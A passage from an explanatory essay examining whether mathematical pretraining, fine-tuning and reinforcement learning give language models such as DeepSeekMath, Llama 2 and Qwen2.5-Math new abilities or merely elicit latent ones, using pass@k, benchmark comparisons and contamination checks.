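The effect of code is less certain. Shao and colleagues conclude that training on code first helps a model learn mathematics, but the model trained first on code finished only 0.9 points above the one trained first on general text. The paper reports one run of each, and two runs of the same recipe could differ by that much.

These controls cannot show whether the small model had a latent ability. Suppose it could already solve 13% of the problems, but only if something led it to write out solutions step by step. General text contains few worked problems, so training on 400 billion tokens of it might leave the score at 3%, while mathematical web pages, which contain many, would raise it to 13%. The scores would be the same as if the pages had taught the model a new ability. To test for this, DeepSeek could have fine-tuned the original 1.3B model on a few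 hundred worked solutions, or sampled it many times on each problem. The paper reports neither test. Even a clear result would not settle the question for the 7B model, which had already trained on far more mathematics.

### Comparing mathematical corpora

DeepSeek also trained the 1.3B model for 150 billion tokens on each of four mathematical collections. MathPile, the smallest, consists mostly of arXiv papers.

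| Corpus | Size in tokens | Passes over the text | MATH | GSM8K | CMATH (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3.0% | 2.9% | 12.3% |
| MathPile | 8.9 billion | 17 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11 | 8.9% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 2.9 | 11.2% | 14.3% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 billion | 1.2 | 13.6% | 23.8% | 41.5% |

The 13.6% here differs from the 13.1% above because the earlier controls used an 89-billion-token version of the corpus from the second round of collection.

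The largest corpus did best, but size and quality are hard to separate. Every run was equally long, so training repeated the smaller corpora many times. *MathCoder2* (2024), which trained a different 1.3B model on several corpora, found that scores usually stopped rising after about three passes, so most of OpenWebMath's eleven passes added little. Shao and colleagues argue that their corpus is also of higher quality, because it already produced higher scores than Proof-Pile-2 after 50 billion tokens, about one pass through Proof-Pile-2. However, their Proof-Pile-2 mixture drew most heavily on its web pages, which the model had seen about twice by then.

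The learning curves fit new capability better than a change of format. The model's scores soon levelled off when it trained on the small collections, but kept rising when it trained on the DeepSeekMath Corpus. A model would learn how to lay out a solution early in training from any of the web collections, so if layout accounted for most of the gain, new pages would have added little later.

The Chinese scores are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On CMATH, a set of school problems in Chinese, the two English web collections raised the score by at most 7.6 points, while DeepSeek's bilingual corpus raised it by 29.2. If training only drew out a general mathematical ability the model already had, the English collections might have raised the Chinese score more. But the bilingual text may also have helped the model read Chinese questions.

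The number of tokens a model was trained on does not show how many it needed. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a general model, on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath. Ordinary training raised its score on a 500-problem subset of MATH from 11.6% to 22.2%. A second version, which learned from only 70% of the tokens, scored 31.0%. DeepSeekMath, trained on 500 billion tokens, scored 34.2% on the same test, but with only 500 problems that lead could be due to chance.

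Lin and colleagues chose the tokens with a reference model, which they had trained on half a billion tokens of carefully selected mathematics. For each token they calculated

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model,

and trained only on the tokens with the highest values. If the model in training has a loss of 3 on a token and the reference model has a loss of 1, the excess is 2, and the token probably contains something worth learning. If both have a loss of 8, perhaps on a random username, the excess is 0 and the token drops out.

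Rho-1 nearly matched DeepSeekMath's score with 3% of the tokens, which could be a sign of elicitation. But 15 billion tokens is still thousands of times more than the MATH training set, and Mistral may have seen more mathematics beforehand than DeepSeek's starting model. The reference model's training data included synthetic problems and solutions from GPT models, so it steered the selection towards text resembling worked exercises. After the same fine-tuning on solutions that use Python, the Mistral version with ordinary training scored 48.4%, Rho-1 51.8% and DeepSeekMath 52.0%, which reduced DeepSeekMath's lead over ordinary training from 12 points to 3.6.

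### Why papers did not help

Minerva took nearly half its training text from arXiv. When DeepSeek trained on such papers alone, MATH scores hardly changed or fell.

| Model and length of training | No further training | MathPile | All of arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 150 billion tokens | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 7B starting model, 40 billion tokens | 12.5% | 11.5% | 11.1% |

Research papers are full of LaTeX, so if unfamiliar notation had been the main reason for low scores, training on papers should have raised the scores. These results are therefore evidence against the idea that Minerva's gain came mostly from learning to read and write formulas.

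*MegaMath* reports a more direct test, close to the control that Minerva lacked. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the same web pages, extracted with two versions of a program. The standard version deleted formulas stored in one common web format, and the modified version kept them. The average score on five mathematical tests rose from 11.2% to 22.0% with the standard version and to 23.8% with the modified one. Some formulas survived in both versions because many pages contain LaTeX as plain text, so the test understates the value of notation. Even so, most of the gain did not depend on the formulas that the standard version deleted.

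The 1.3B model may have learned something from the arXiv papers that its scores did not show. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, it scored 19.5% before training on the papers and 9.0% afterwards. A score of 9% means that the model often failed to give a valid answer, so anything it had learned from the papers would have been hard to detect. Shao and colleagues warn that papers might help larger models, or help in combination with other text. They kept arXiv papers in DeepSeekMath's training mix, as 10% of the tokens.

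The form of the text seems to matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues had language models extract questions and answers from web pages and fill in missing steps. The small model averaged 48.8% on the five tests after training on 5 billion tokens of this text, compared with 28.3% after 5 billion tokens of carefully filtered web pages. Both datasets came from the web, but the models that rewrote the pages had up to 72 billion parameters and could have added mathematics of their own. This comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the question-and-answer format and how much from the added steps.

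### Gains and losses outside mathematics

The mathematical training also improved the 7B model on tests that are not mainly about mathematics. Its score rose from 49.1% to 54.9% on MMLU, and from 55.2% to 59.5% on BBH, a set of 23 hard tasks that mostly need several steps of reasoning. Most MMLU questions are not mathematical, and web pages about mathematics can teach a model little about those.

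The 1.3B model shows the effect more clearly. It began at 24.5% on MMLU, no better than guessing. After 400 billion tokens of general text it scored 25.9%, and after 150 billion tokens of mathematics it scored 32.3%. The mathematical pages probably taught it to work through a question and finish with one of the options, which let it use knowledge it already had, since they are unlikely to have taught it more general knowledge than the general text did. That would be elicitation, and the same habit must account for some of the gain on MATH. But MATH has no options, so learning to finish with an answer would add fewer points there.

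DeepSeekMath lost coding skill only relative to the finished version of its starting model, falling from 43.2% to 40.9% on HumanEval and from 60.4% to 52.6% on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Its training branched off from an earlier copy, from before the learning-rate cut, which scored 40.2% and 52.6%. DeepSeekMath therefore kept the coding skill it started with but missed the improvement that the cut brought to the finished version.

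Code made up a fifth of the 7B model's training, which probably protected its programming ability. When the small model trained on 150 billion tokens of mathematics without code, its MBPP score fell from 40.0% to 17.0% and its HumanEval score fell from 25.0% to 12.2%, the same HumanEval score as before it had trained on code. Mixing code and mathematics from the start preserved both skills, with scores of 29.3% on HumanEval and 39.4% on MBPP. Llemma's programming ability may have suffered in a similar way.

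### Fine-tuning on 776,000 examples

For supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek collected 776,000 problems with solutions in English and Chinese, including the training problems from MATH and GSM8K. The solutions were written in words, as programs, or as a mix of the two. The training ran for 500 steps of 256 sequences, each up to 4,000 tokens long, so it covered at most about half a billion tokens, a thousandth as many as continued pretraining. It raised the MATH score by 10.6 points.

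A gain from so little training looks like elicitation, and another experiment on the same base model partly supports that. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) skipped the fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly, with about 8,000 problems. The score on 500 MATH problems rose from 19.4% to 39.6%. But the base model was tested without solved examples in the prompt, and it had already scored 36.2% on the full test set with DeepSeek's few-shot prompt. A better prompt could therefore have produced nearly all of the apparent doubling. On GSM8K, the same training raised the score from 28.4% to 78.5%, well above the base model's few-shot score of 64.2%, so prompting does not explain all of the improvement.

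Fine-tuning can also add new capability, though. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7B mathematical model with a version fine-tuned on a much stronger model's solutions. The fine-tuned version had a clearly higher pass@k at every k tested. DeepSeek's 776,000 solutions may also have added some capability, but the DeepSeekMath paper doesn't report pass@k for the model before fine-tuning, which could show whether they did.

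### Reinforcement learning by comparing a group of answers

In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used a method of its own, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each receives a reward r. Its advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

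Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes every token of the first solution more likely and every token of the others less likely. PPO, an older method, estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would take.

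With these simple rewards, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its sampled solutions are wrong, because every reward equals the average. It can therefore learn only from problems it already solves at least occasionally. DeepSeek eased this limit by drawing 64 solutions per question and by taking its rewards from a separate model trained to judge solutions, which can rate one wrong answer above another. It also added a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, which is the KL term in the theory of reweighting.

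This training raised the MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%. It also raised majority-voting scores but left pass@k unchanged. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 35%, so that the majority vote picks the wrong one. If training changes the shares to 45% and 25%, the vote picks the right answer, and a single sample is also right more often. But pass@64 was already practically 100%, so it has almost no room to rise. Shao and colleagues conclude that the improvement seems to come from favouring correct answers already among the model's samples "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". They suggest that pass@k may not have improved because they used only questions from the fine-tuning data and a plain sampling method.

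### Whether the pass@k result holds more widely

The finding comes from one model and two benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, but later researchers have tested it on many others. Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

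Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved in under 5% of samples. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one of these solutions had correct reasoning. The same was true of 23 out of 25 for the trained model.

Other tests agree but are less informative than they look. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a public version that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. The single-answer score on 500 MATH problems rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, while pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0%. With so few problems left to solve, pass@256 could hardly have risen. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model had missed before reinforcement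 learning and solved after it. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples and was right 23.5% of the time on average, so these problems were never far beyond its ability.

Zeng and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning raised the pass@k of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model by 13 to 30 points on two sets of contest problems, and the gap persisted up to 128 samples. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model stayed about 10% ahead of its fine-tuned predecessor on programming problems even at 1,024 samples. Guessing rarely produces a working program, so the programming result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve given many samples.

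Details of the algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. *ReCo* (2026) found that GRPO reinforces already common solutions more than rare ones, simply because they turn up more often in the samples. Correcting for this improved pass@k at high k while keeping single-answer scores competitive. DeepSeekMath's unchanged pass@k is therefore a result for one way of training, and a different reward or sampling method might have changed it.

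In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues compared the pass@k of the fine-tuned model with that of the final model, so their result concerns only the 4.9 points gained from reinforcement learning. Their paper does not include the same comparison between the starting model and the model after continued pretraining, which would have tested the much larger gain of 23.7 points.

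## Llama 2 without mathematical pretraining

*Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the many-samples test that is missing for DeepSeek's starting model, run on Llama 2 7B, the general-purpose model behind Code Llama and Llemma. Llama 2 had no separate stage of mathematical training. Its first answer was right for 7.9% of the problems, but at least one of 256 answers was right for 72.0%. Fine-tuning the model on 480,000 synthetic problems with worked solutions raised its single-answer score to 40.6%, just above the lowest human score.

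Li and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 already had strong mathematical ability and lacked only reliability. If they are right, Llemma's and DeepSeekMath's long training runs may have been an expensive way to elicit abilities that a model without mathematical pretraining already had.

### Fine-tuning before the sampling

The 72.0% comes from a version of Llama 2 that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 7,500 examples so that it would answer in the expected form. Its first-answer scores match those of a version trained on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger OpenAI model. The base model solves 3.2% of MATH with only a few-shot prompt, so this small amount of fine-tuning had already more than doubled its score.

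The researchers cite earlier work on chat assistants as evidence that the fine-tuning adds no capability, but that assumes part of what the experiment is meant to show. Still, the model solved 72.0% of the 500-problem subset of MATH used for the test, or 360 competition problems. It can hardly have learned to do that from 7,500 fine-tuning examples, which contain only about two million tokens. If most of those successes are genuine, most of the ability behind them came from pretraining.

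Ordinary pretraining includes mathematics, though. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens of general text. If 1% of that was mathematical, it included 20 billion tokens of mathematics, about half as many as Minerva's collection. The result could therefore show that a model doesn't need a separate mathematical stage, but not that it doesn't need mathematical text.

### From 7,500 examples to 480,000

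Fine-tuning on all 7,500 real training problems in MATH gave a score of 8.4%, and the score was still rising as problems were added. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo write more. For each one, it wrote a new problem modelled on a real one, tried to solve it, corrected any flaws it found, and then wrote a step-by-step solution.

One real problem asks for the sum of the two consecutive integers on either side of log₁₀ 28471. GPT-4 Turbo first rewrote it with log₂ 16384. Its check showed that 16384 is 2¹⁴, so the logarithm is exactly 14 and the question has no single answer. It then changed the number to 10,000, which lies between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴, making the answer 13 + 14 = 27. This checking step added about one point to the MATH score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

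| Training examples | MATH score, real problems | MATH score, synthetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| 940 | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 1,880 | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 3,750 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| 7,500 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| 480,000 | | 40.6% |

The synthetic problems worked almost as well as the real ones. Each of the first three doublings multiplied the score by about 1.27. Six more doublings at that rate would have given 32%, and the model did somewhat better than that. The score had not levelled off at 480,000 examples.

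To check whether GPT-4 Turbo had put test problems into the training set, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model's loss on MATH test problems with its loss on newly written problems of the same kind. The losses were 0.59 and 0.58. The loss was only 0.39 on training problems with newly written answers, so training on the test problems would have clearly lowered the loss on them. Leaked test problems therefore probably do not explain the 40.6%.

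### How many of the 256 answers were lucky

Li and colleagues point out that 72.0% is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 64.5%, but GPT-4 Turbo had no answer key to pick out its best attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the key matters, using the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on 128 MATH problems. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Without the key, the best of three selection methods (majority voting and two that used a separate scoring model) improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

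Lucky guesses also count toward pass@256. A program that picked at random from 200 plausible answers, one of them right, would score 0.5% on its first answers and 72% on pass@256. But Llama 2 scored much higher than 0.5% on its first answers, and many MATH answers are fractions or algebraic expressions that are hard to guess.

Brown and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Pythia-160M, a base model with about a fortieth of Llama 2 7B's parameters. It solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Few people would say that it already had the ability to solve most of MATH. However, it was given 39 times as many samples per problem as Llama 2, so we can't infer from its results how many of Llama 2's successes were lucky guesses.

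Minerva's false-positive rates, about 8% for problems solved by voting and 30% for those that only pass@256 picked up, allow a rough estimate. Suppose majority voting would raise Llama 2's 7.9% to 14%, about the same proportional gain as for the smallest Minerva. That leaves 58 points that depend on rarer answers. With Minerva's error rates, the share of problems solved soundly at least once would be

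0.92 × 14% + 0.70 × 58% ≈ 53%.

That would still be well above 40.6%, and the elicitation argument would still hold. But Llama 2 is much weaker than Minerva 62B, so its rare right answers are more likely to be lucky. If 60% of them were false, the estimate would fall to 36%. It would equal the fine-tuned model's 40.6% if about 52% were false. Li and colleagues do not report reading the successful MATH samples, so their paper doesn't show whether Llama 2's share of false answers is above or below 52%.

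Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, give reasons to expect a high rate of false positives, which are right answers with wrong reasoning. They had people check the reasoning behind right answers from Llama 3 models and specialised Qwen2.5-Math models, all of them already fine-tuned. Wrong reasoning was more common on harder benchmarks, and on AIME contest problems it was more common in the general Llama models than in the mathematical ones. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. These errors affected pass@k more than methods that select a single answer. However, the checkers were strict and counted a solution as false if it skipped essential steps.

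One pair of answers in Li and colleagues' paper shows that the model could solve a problem but not reliably. The problem gives f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). When the model picked its most probable tokens, it calculated all three values correctly but made a mistake putting them over a common denominator and answered 19/3. In a random sample, it added 2, 5/3 and 1 correctly to get 14/3. The elicitation argument is convincing for this problem, since the model plainly had the right method. It is unclear how many of the 360 successes resemble this one.

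### Later tests with checked reasoning

On easier problems, correct answers usually come from sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems from the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and over 90% had sound reasoning. On the hardest of these problems, where at most a tenth of the model's samples were correct, they read 15 solutions. Eleven were sound, one was not, and the other three were for a problem with a wrong answer key. This makes Llama 2's 97.7% pass@256 on GSM8K fairly believable, but GSM8K's school word problems are much easier than the problems in MATH.

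Yue and colleagues drew many samples from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with no fine-tuning and no solved examples in the prompt, a cleaner design than that of the Llama 2 experiment. They read every solution that reached the right answer on the 2024 AIME problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of samples. Excluding one unclear case, there were six such problems, and five had at least one sound solution. This supports elicitation on problems harder than most of MATH, though six problems is a very small sample.

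Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a larger scale by having a second language model judge each solution. They define a stricter pass@k that counts a sample only if its answer and its reasoning are both right. With G samples for a problem, of which D pass both tests, it is

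1 − C(G − D, k) / C(G, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 20 of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only two have sound reasoning. At k = 256, the ordinary pass@k is 99.7% and the strict version is 44%.

They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On the AIME of 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k but stayed clearly behind under the strict version of the metric, even at 1,024 samples. On the 500-problem subset of MATH, however, the base model found sound solutions within a few tries, so training could add little. The researchers could not tell whether these problems were easy for the model or it had seen them in pretraining.

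These results conflict less than they appear to. Yue and colleagues found that a base model can produce a sound solution to most of the AIME problems it ever gets right, but it can still produce such solutions too rarely to match a trained model at a fixed number of samples. Relying on a model to judge the solutions is a weak point, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and several open models were poor at spotting flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by using a newer model, running it several times on each solution and checking some of its verdicts by hand.

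This evidence leaves the question open for Llama 2. Qwen2.5 models had probably seen far more mathematics in pretraining than Llama 2, so their sound solutions are weak evidence that an ordinary model from 2023 could produce such solutions too.

### Learning from GPT-4 Turbo's solutions

Even if Llama 2 could already solve many of the problems, the 480,000 solutions may also have taught it new methods. The researchers' main evidence against this is that pass@256 hardly changed as they added training examples, while the share of samples with the right answer rose steeply. If GPT-4 Turbo's solutions had taught the model new methods, one would expect it to start solving problems it had previously missed in all 256 samples.

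Guessing also weakens this argument. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the model at first solves 40 soundly and guesses the right answer to another 32 at least once in 256 samples. If training then teaches it to solve 25 of those 32 properly, pass@256 stays at 72% despite this improvement.

Li and colleagues also describe the improvement as greater accuracy at each step. From GSM8K results, they estimate that the chance of getting a step right rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000. For a five-step problem, that raises the chance of a right answer from 31% to 74%. Calculation errors fell faster than reasoning errors. More reliable arithmetic looks more like elicitation than learning a new method does, but a model can also learn to calculate better from hundreds of thousands of worked examples.

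The choice of training problems mattered more than one would expect if the model lacked only reliability. Llama 2 models trained on GSM8K-style problems did considerably worse on MATH than those trained on MATH-style problems. The researchers also tested the 70-billion-parameter model on a Hungarian school-leaving exam, which people marked by hand. It scored 22% after training on 480,000 GSM8K-style examples and 59% after training on the same number of MATH-style examples. Both sets give ample practice in writing out steps and finishing with an answer, so the extra 37 points must come from something specific to harder mathematics, which the model either learned from GPT-4 Turbo or could use only after seeing examples of it.

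In Yue and colleagues' comparison, the model fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger teacher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had a higher pass@k, which suggests that a stronger teacher can pass on new abilities. But DeepSeek-R1's solutions were long and exploratory, while GPT-4 Turbo's were short, so the effect on Llama 2 may have been smaller.

An experimenter could remove the stronger teacher model by having Llama 2 write its own solutions to the MATH training problems, keeping those with correct answers, and fine-tuning it on them. A score near 40% would be strong evidence of elicitation. The paper does not report this experiment, and its results are consistent with both explanations.

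### Llama 2 and DeepSeekMath on other mathematics

The fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 40.6% on MATH, compared with 36.2% for DeepSeekMath after continued pretraining but before fine-tuning. However, Llama 2 had been fine-tuned on problems modelled on the MATH training set, while DeepSeekMath was given only a few-shot prompt. After fine-tuning on 776,000 examples, DeepSeekMath scored 46.8%.

Llama 2's best results also come from two different models. One was trained on 960,000 GSM8K-style problems and scored 82.6% on GSM8K, and the other was trained on 480,000 MATH-style problems and scored 40.6% on MATH. DeepSeekMath is a single model that also handles Chinese problems and can solve problems by writing programs. Li and colleagues report no results for Llama 2 7B with Python, in Chinese or on formal proofs. Their further tests of the 7B model used two sets of elementary word problems, on which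 its scores improved with more data. The similar MATH scores therefore show that training on MATH-style problems can make up for missing mathematical pretraining on that one test, but they provide little evidence about other mathematics.

A comparison with Llemma better separates the effect of pretraining from that of practice. After fine-tuning on the same synthetic problems, Llemma 7B scored 47.2% on MATH and Llama 2 scored 40.6%. Llemma's lead was 14.8 points before any fine-tuning, 5.8 after fine-tuning on MetaMathQA, and 6.6 after fine-tuning on the much more effective synthetic set. Practice closed more than half of the gap in both cases, but about six points remained even when both models scored above 40%. On GSM8K, the lead was only 1.6 points. Llemma's further training on code and mathematics evidently gave it an advantage on competition problems that 480,000 worked examples did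 not eliminate.

A larger model can make up for the lack of mathematical pretraining. With the same synthetic data and no such pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 44.9% and the 70-billion-parameter version reached 52.8%.

### The elicitation account of post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the bulk of its pretraining. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open OLMoE models, argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. Lambert compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new car and then gains most of its speed by adjusting it. Better post-training alone raised OLMoE's average score on a set of tests from 35 to 48.

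Lambert's main example from mathematics is reinforcement learning. Developers once fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million worked problems, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gives much higher scores. A few thousand rewards contain very little mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. This is a good argument about reinforcement learning if both methods start from equally strong base models. It applies less well to Llama 2, which improved by training on hundreds of thousands of solutions.

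It also bears less on continued pretraining than it may seem to, because Lambert counts "mid-training", which includes training on high-quality web text near the end of pretraining, as part of post-training. Much of what DeepSeek did to make DeepSeekMath could therefore count as elicitation by definition, without any measurement. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills and writes that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

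The superficial alignment hypothesis is an older and stronger form of this idea. It comes from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, which turned a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use, so a small set of examples should be enough. Lambert rejects this version, arguing that changes in how a model reasons are much more than changes of style.

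The hypothesis holds up quite well for assistant-like answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that examples and hints in the prompt can get a base model to answer much as a fine-tuned assistant does. The hypothesis is harder to support for mathematics. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), simple changes at a model's output made it safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the fully trained model on school word problems.

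Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding and other tasks. Accuracy followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b),

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each curve. Each doubling of the data thus multiplied accuracy by the same factor. On GSM8K, mistakes in format had mostly gone after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning kept falling up to the full training set of about 7,500.

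Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 *LIMA* examples or 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time. Judgements of style can therefore hide a large difference in accuracy. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification.

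Their results refute the claim that a handful of examples is enough for mathematics, and Llama 2's steady improvement from 7,500 to 480,000 examples is consistent with them. The results do not rule out elicitation, because the power law describes first-answer accuracy, which can rise for a long time as a model becomes more reliable at things it could already do. To detect new capability, the researchers would have needed to sample each model many times and check the reasoning.

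*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) answers this criticism by making the hypothesis a matter of degree. It defines the complexity of a task, for a given model and target score, as the length in bits of the shortest program that gets the model to that score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or new weights. A task is superficial for a model if a short program gets it to a high score. The paper doesn't fix how short or how high, so a task can be superficial at a target score of 70% and not at 90%. No one can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper limit on the task's complexity.

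On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the base model Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. Olmo3 7B scored at most 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. After pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training lets much shorter programs reach them. However, the post-training data included GSM8K training problems, which could explain some of the reduction in program length.

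The same measure gives a rough size for Llama 2's fine-tuning. If each example has 300 tokens and each token compresses to one bit, the 480,000 solutions take up 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes. That is about a thousandth of the model's size, but about 33,000 times as long as the program that was enough for Olmo3 32B on GSM8K. Unlike the 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues trained, 18 megabytes could contain the mathematics behind the gain, since the plain text of a mathematics textbook takes up only about one megabyte.

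## Qwen2.5-Math: more mathematics, higher scores and test problems in the training data

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024 with a mathematical corpus of more than a trillion tokens, about eight times the size of DeepSeek's. After continued pretraining alone, the largest version solved 66.8% of the MATH test problems with one attempt at each. The fine-tuned versions exceeded four of the six human scores. In 2025, researchers found that one of the models could complete many MATH problems verbatim when given only the opening words. Another group found that reinforcement learning raised the same model's score even when the rewards were random.

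### Training text from earlier models

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two generations of models, each with versions of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The first generation, Qwen2-Math, was trained on a corpus of 700 billion tokens from web pages, code, encyclopedias, exam questions and synthetic text. The team collected web pages much as DeepSeek had and used a small language model to score their quality. A general model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, then extracted questions and answers from the text, improved them and wrote new ones.

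The Qwen team added web pages, books and code, especially in Chinese, to the training data for Qwen2.5-Math, and used Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct to generate more problems and solutions. Their report doesn't give the synthetic share of the corpus or the number of tokens each model was trained on.

The synthetic text makes continued pretraining harder to distinguish from supervised fine-tuning. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which generated the text, had already been trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Qwen2.5-Math could learn that model's methods and way of laying out solutions during pretraining.

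| Size | Qwen2 (general) | Qwen2-Math | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 44.4% | 49.8% |
| 7B | 44.2% | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| 72B | 51.1% | 60.5% | 66.8% |

These are single-answer scores for base models with a few-shot prompt. All three Qwen2.5-Math models passed the lowest human score, 40%, which Minerva, Llemma and DeepSeekMath had not done under these conditions. The largest also passed the second-lowest human score, 65%, by less than two points.

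The general Qwen2 7B had already passed 40% on MATH without a separate mathematical stage. The first round of mathematical training added 22.7 points to the smallest model, 6.2 to the middle one and 9.4 to the largest, whereas with Minerva the smallest model had gained the least. The larger Qwen2 models had probably learned much of the material during general training, either from other mathematics or from copies of the test. The second step, from Qwen2-Math to Qwen2.5-Math, added another 5 to 6 points, but it used both a larger corpus and a better starting model.

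### Four of the six human scores

Alibaba then fine-tuned the models on 2.5 million solutions in words and a smaller set that used Python. Earlier models had generated many solutions to each problem, and the team kept those that had the right answer and scored well with a reward model, a network that rates solutions. The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 66,000 problems, using DeepSeek's GRPO method.

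Yang and colleagues chose only problems that their fine-tuned models had solved in two to five of eight attempts. They left out harder problems because a model that succeeds less often "lacks the fundamental capability to learn from them". This stage was therefore meant to make the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, which is elicitation.

| Size | One answer | Vote over 8 | Reward model's pick of 8 | Python, one answer | Python, vote over 8 | Python, reward model's pick of 8 |
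|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75.8% | 80.3% | 83.9% | 79.9% | 85.3% | 88.9% |
| 7B | 83.6% | 87.1% | 88.5% | 85.2% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| 72B | 85.9% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.9% |

With one answer and no tools, all three models passed the human scores of 40%, 65%, 70% and 75%, though the smallest model passed 75% by less than a point. Without Python, none reached the two best students' 90%, even with eight attempts. The 7B and 72B models passed 90% with Python and eight attempts, but the students worked by hand. Each student answered only 20 problems, so a model score of 85.9% is not clearly worse than 18 correct answers or clearly better than 15.

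### How the team filtered out test problems

To remove test problems from the pretraining text, Yang and colleagues looked for runs of 13 words or symbols shared with MATH or GSM8K. They discarded a matching text only if the length of the longest common subsequence (the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order), divided by the length of a text, also exceeded 0.6. They do not specify which text's length they used. If they used the training document's, a test problem copied into a long web page would have passed the filter.

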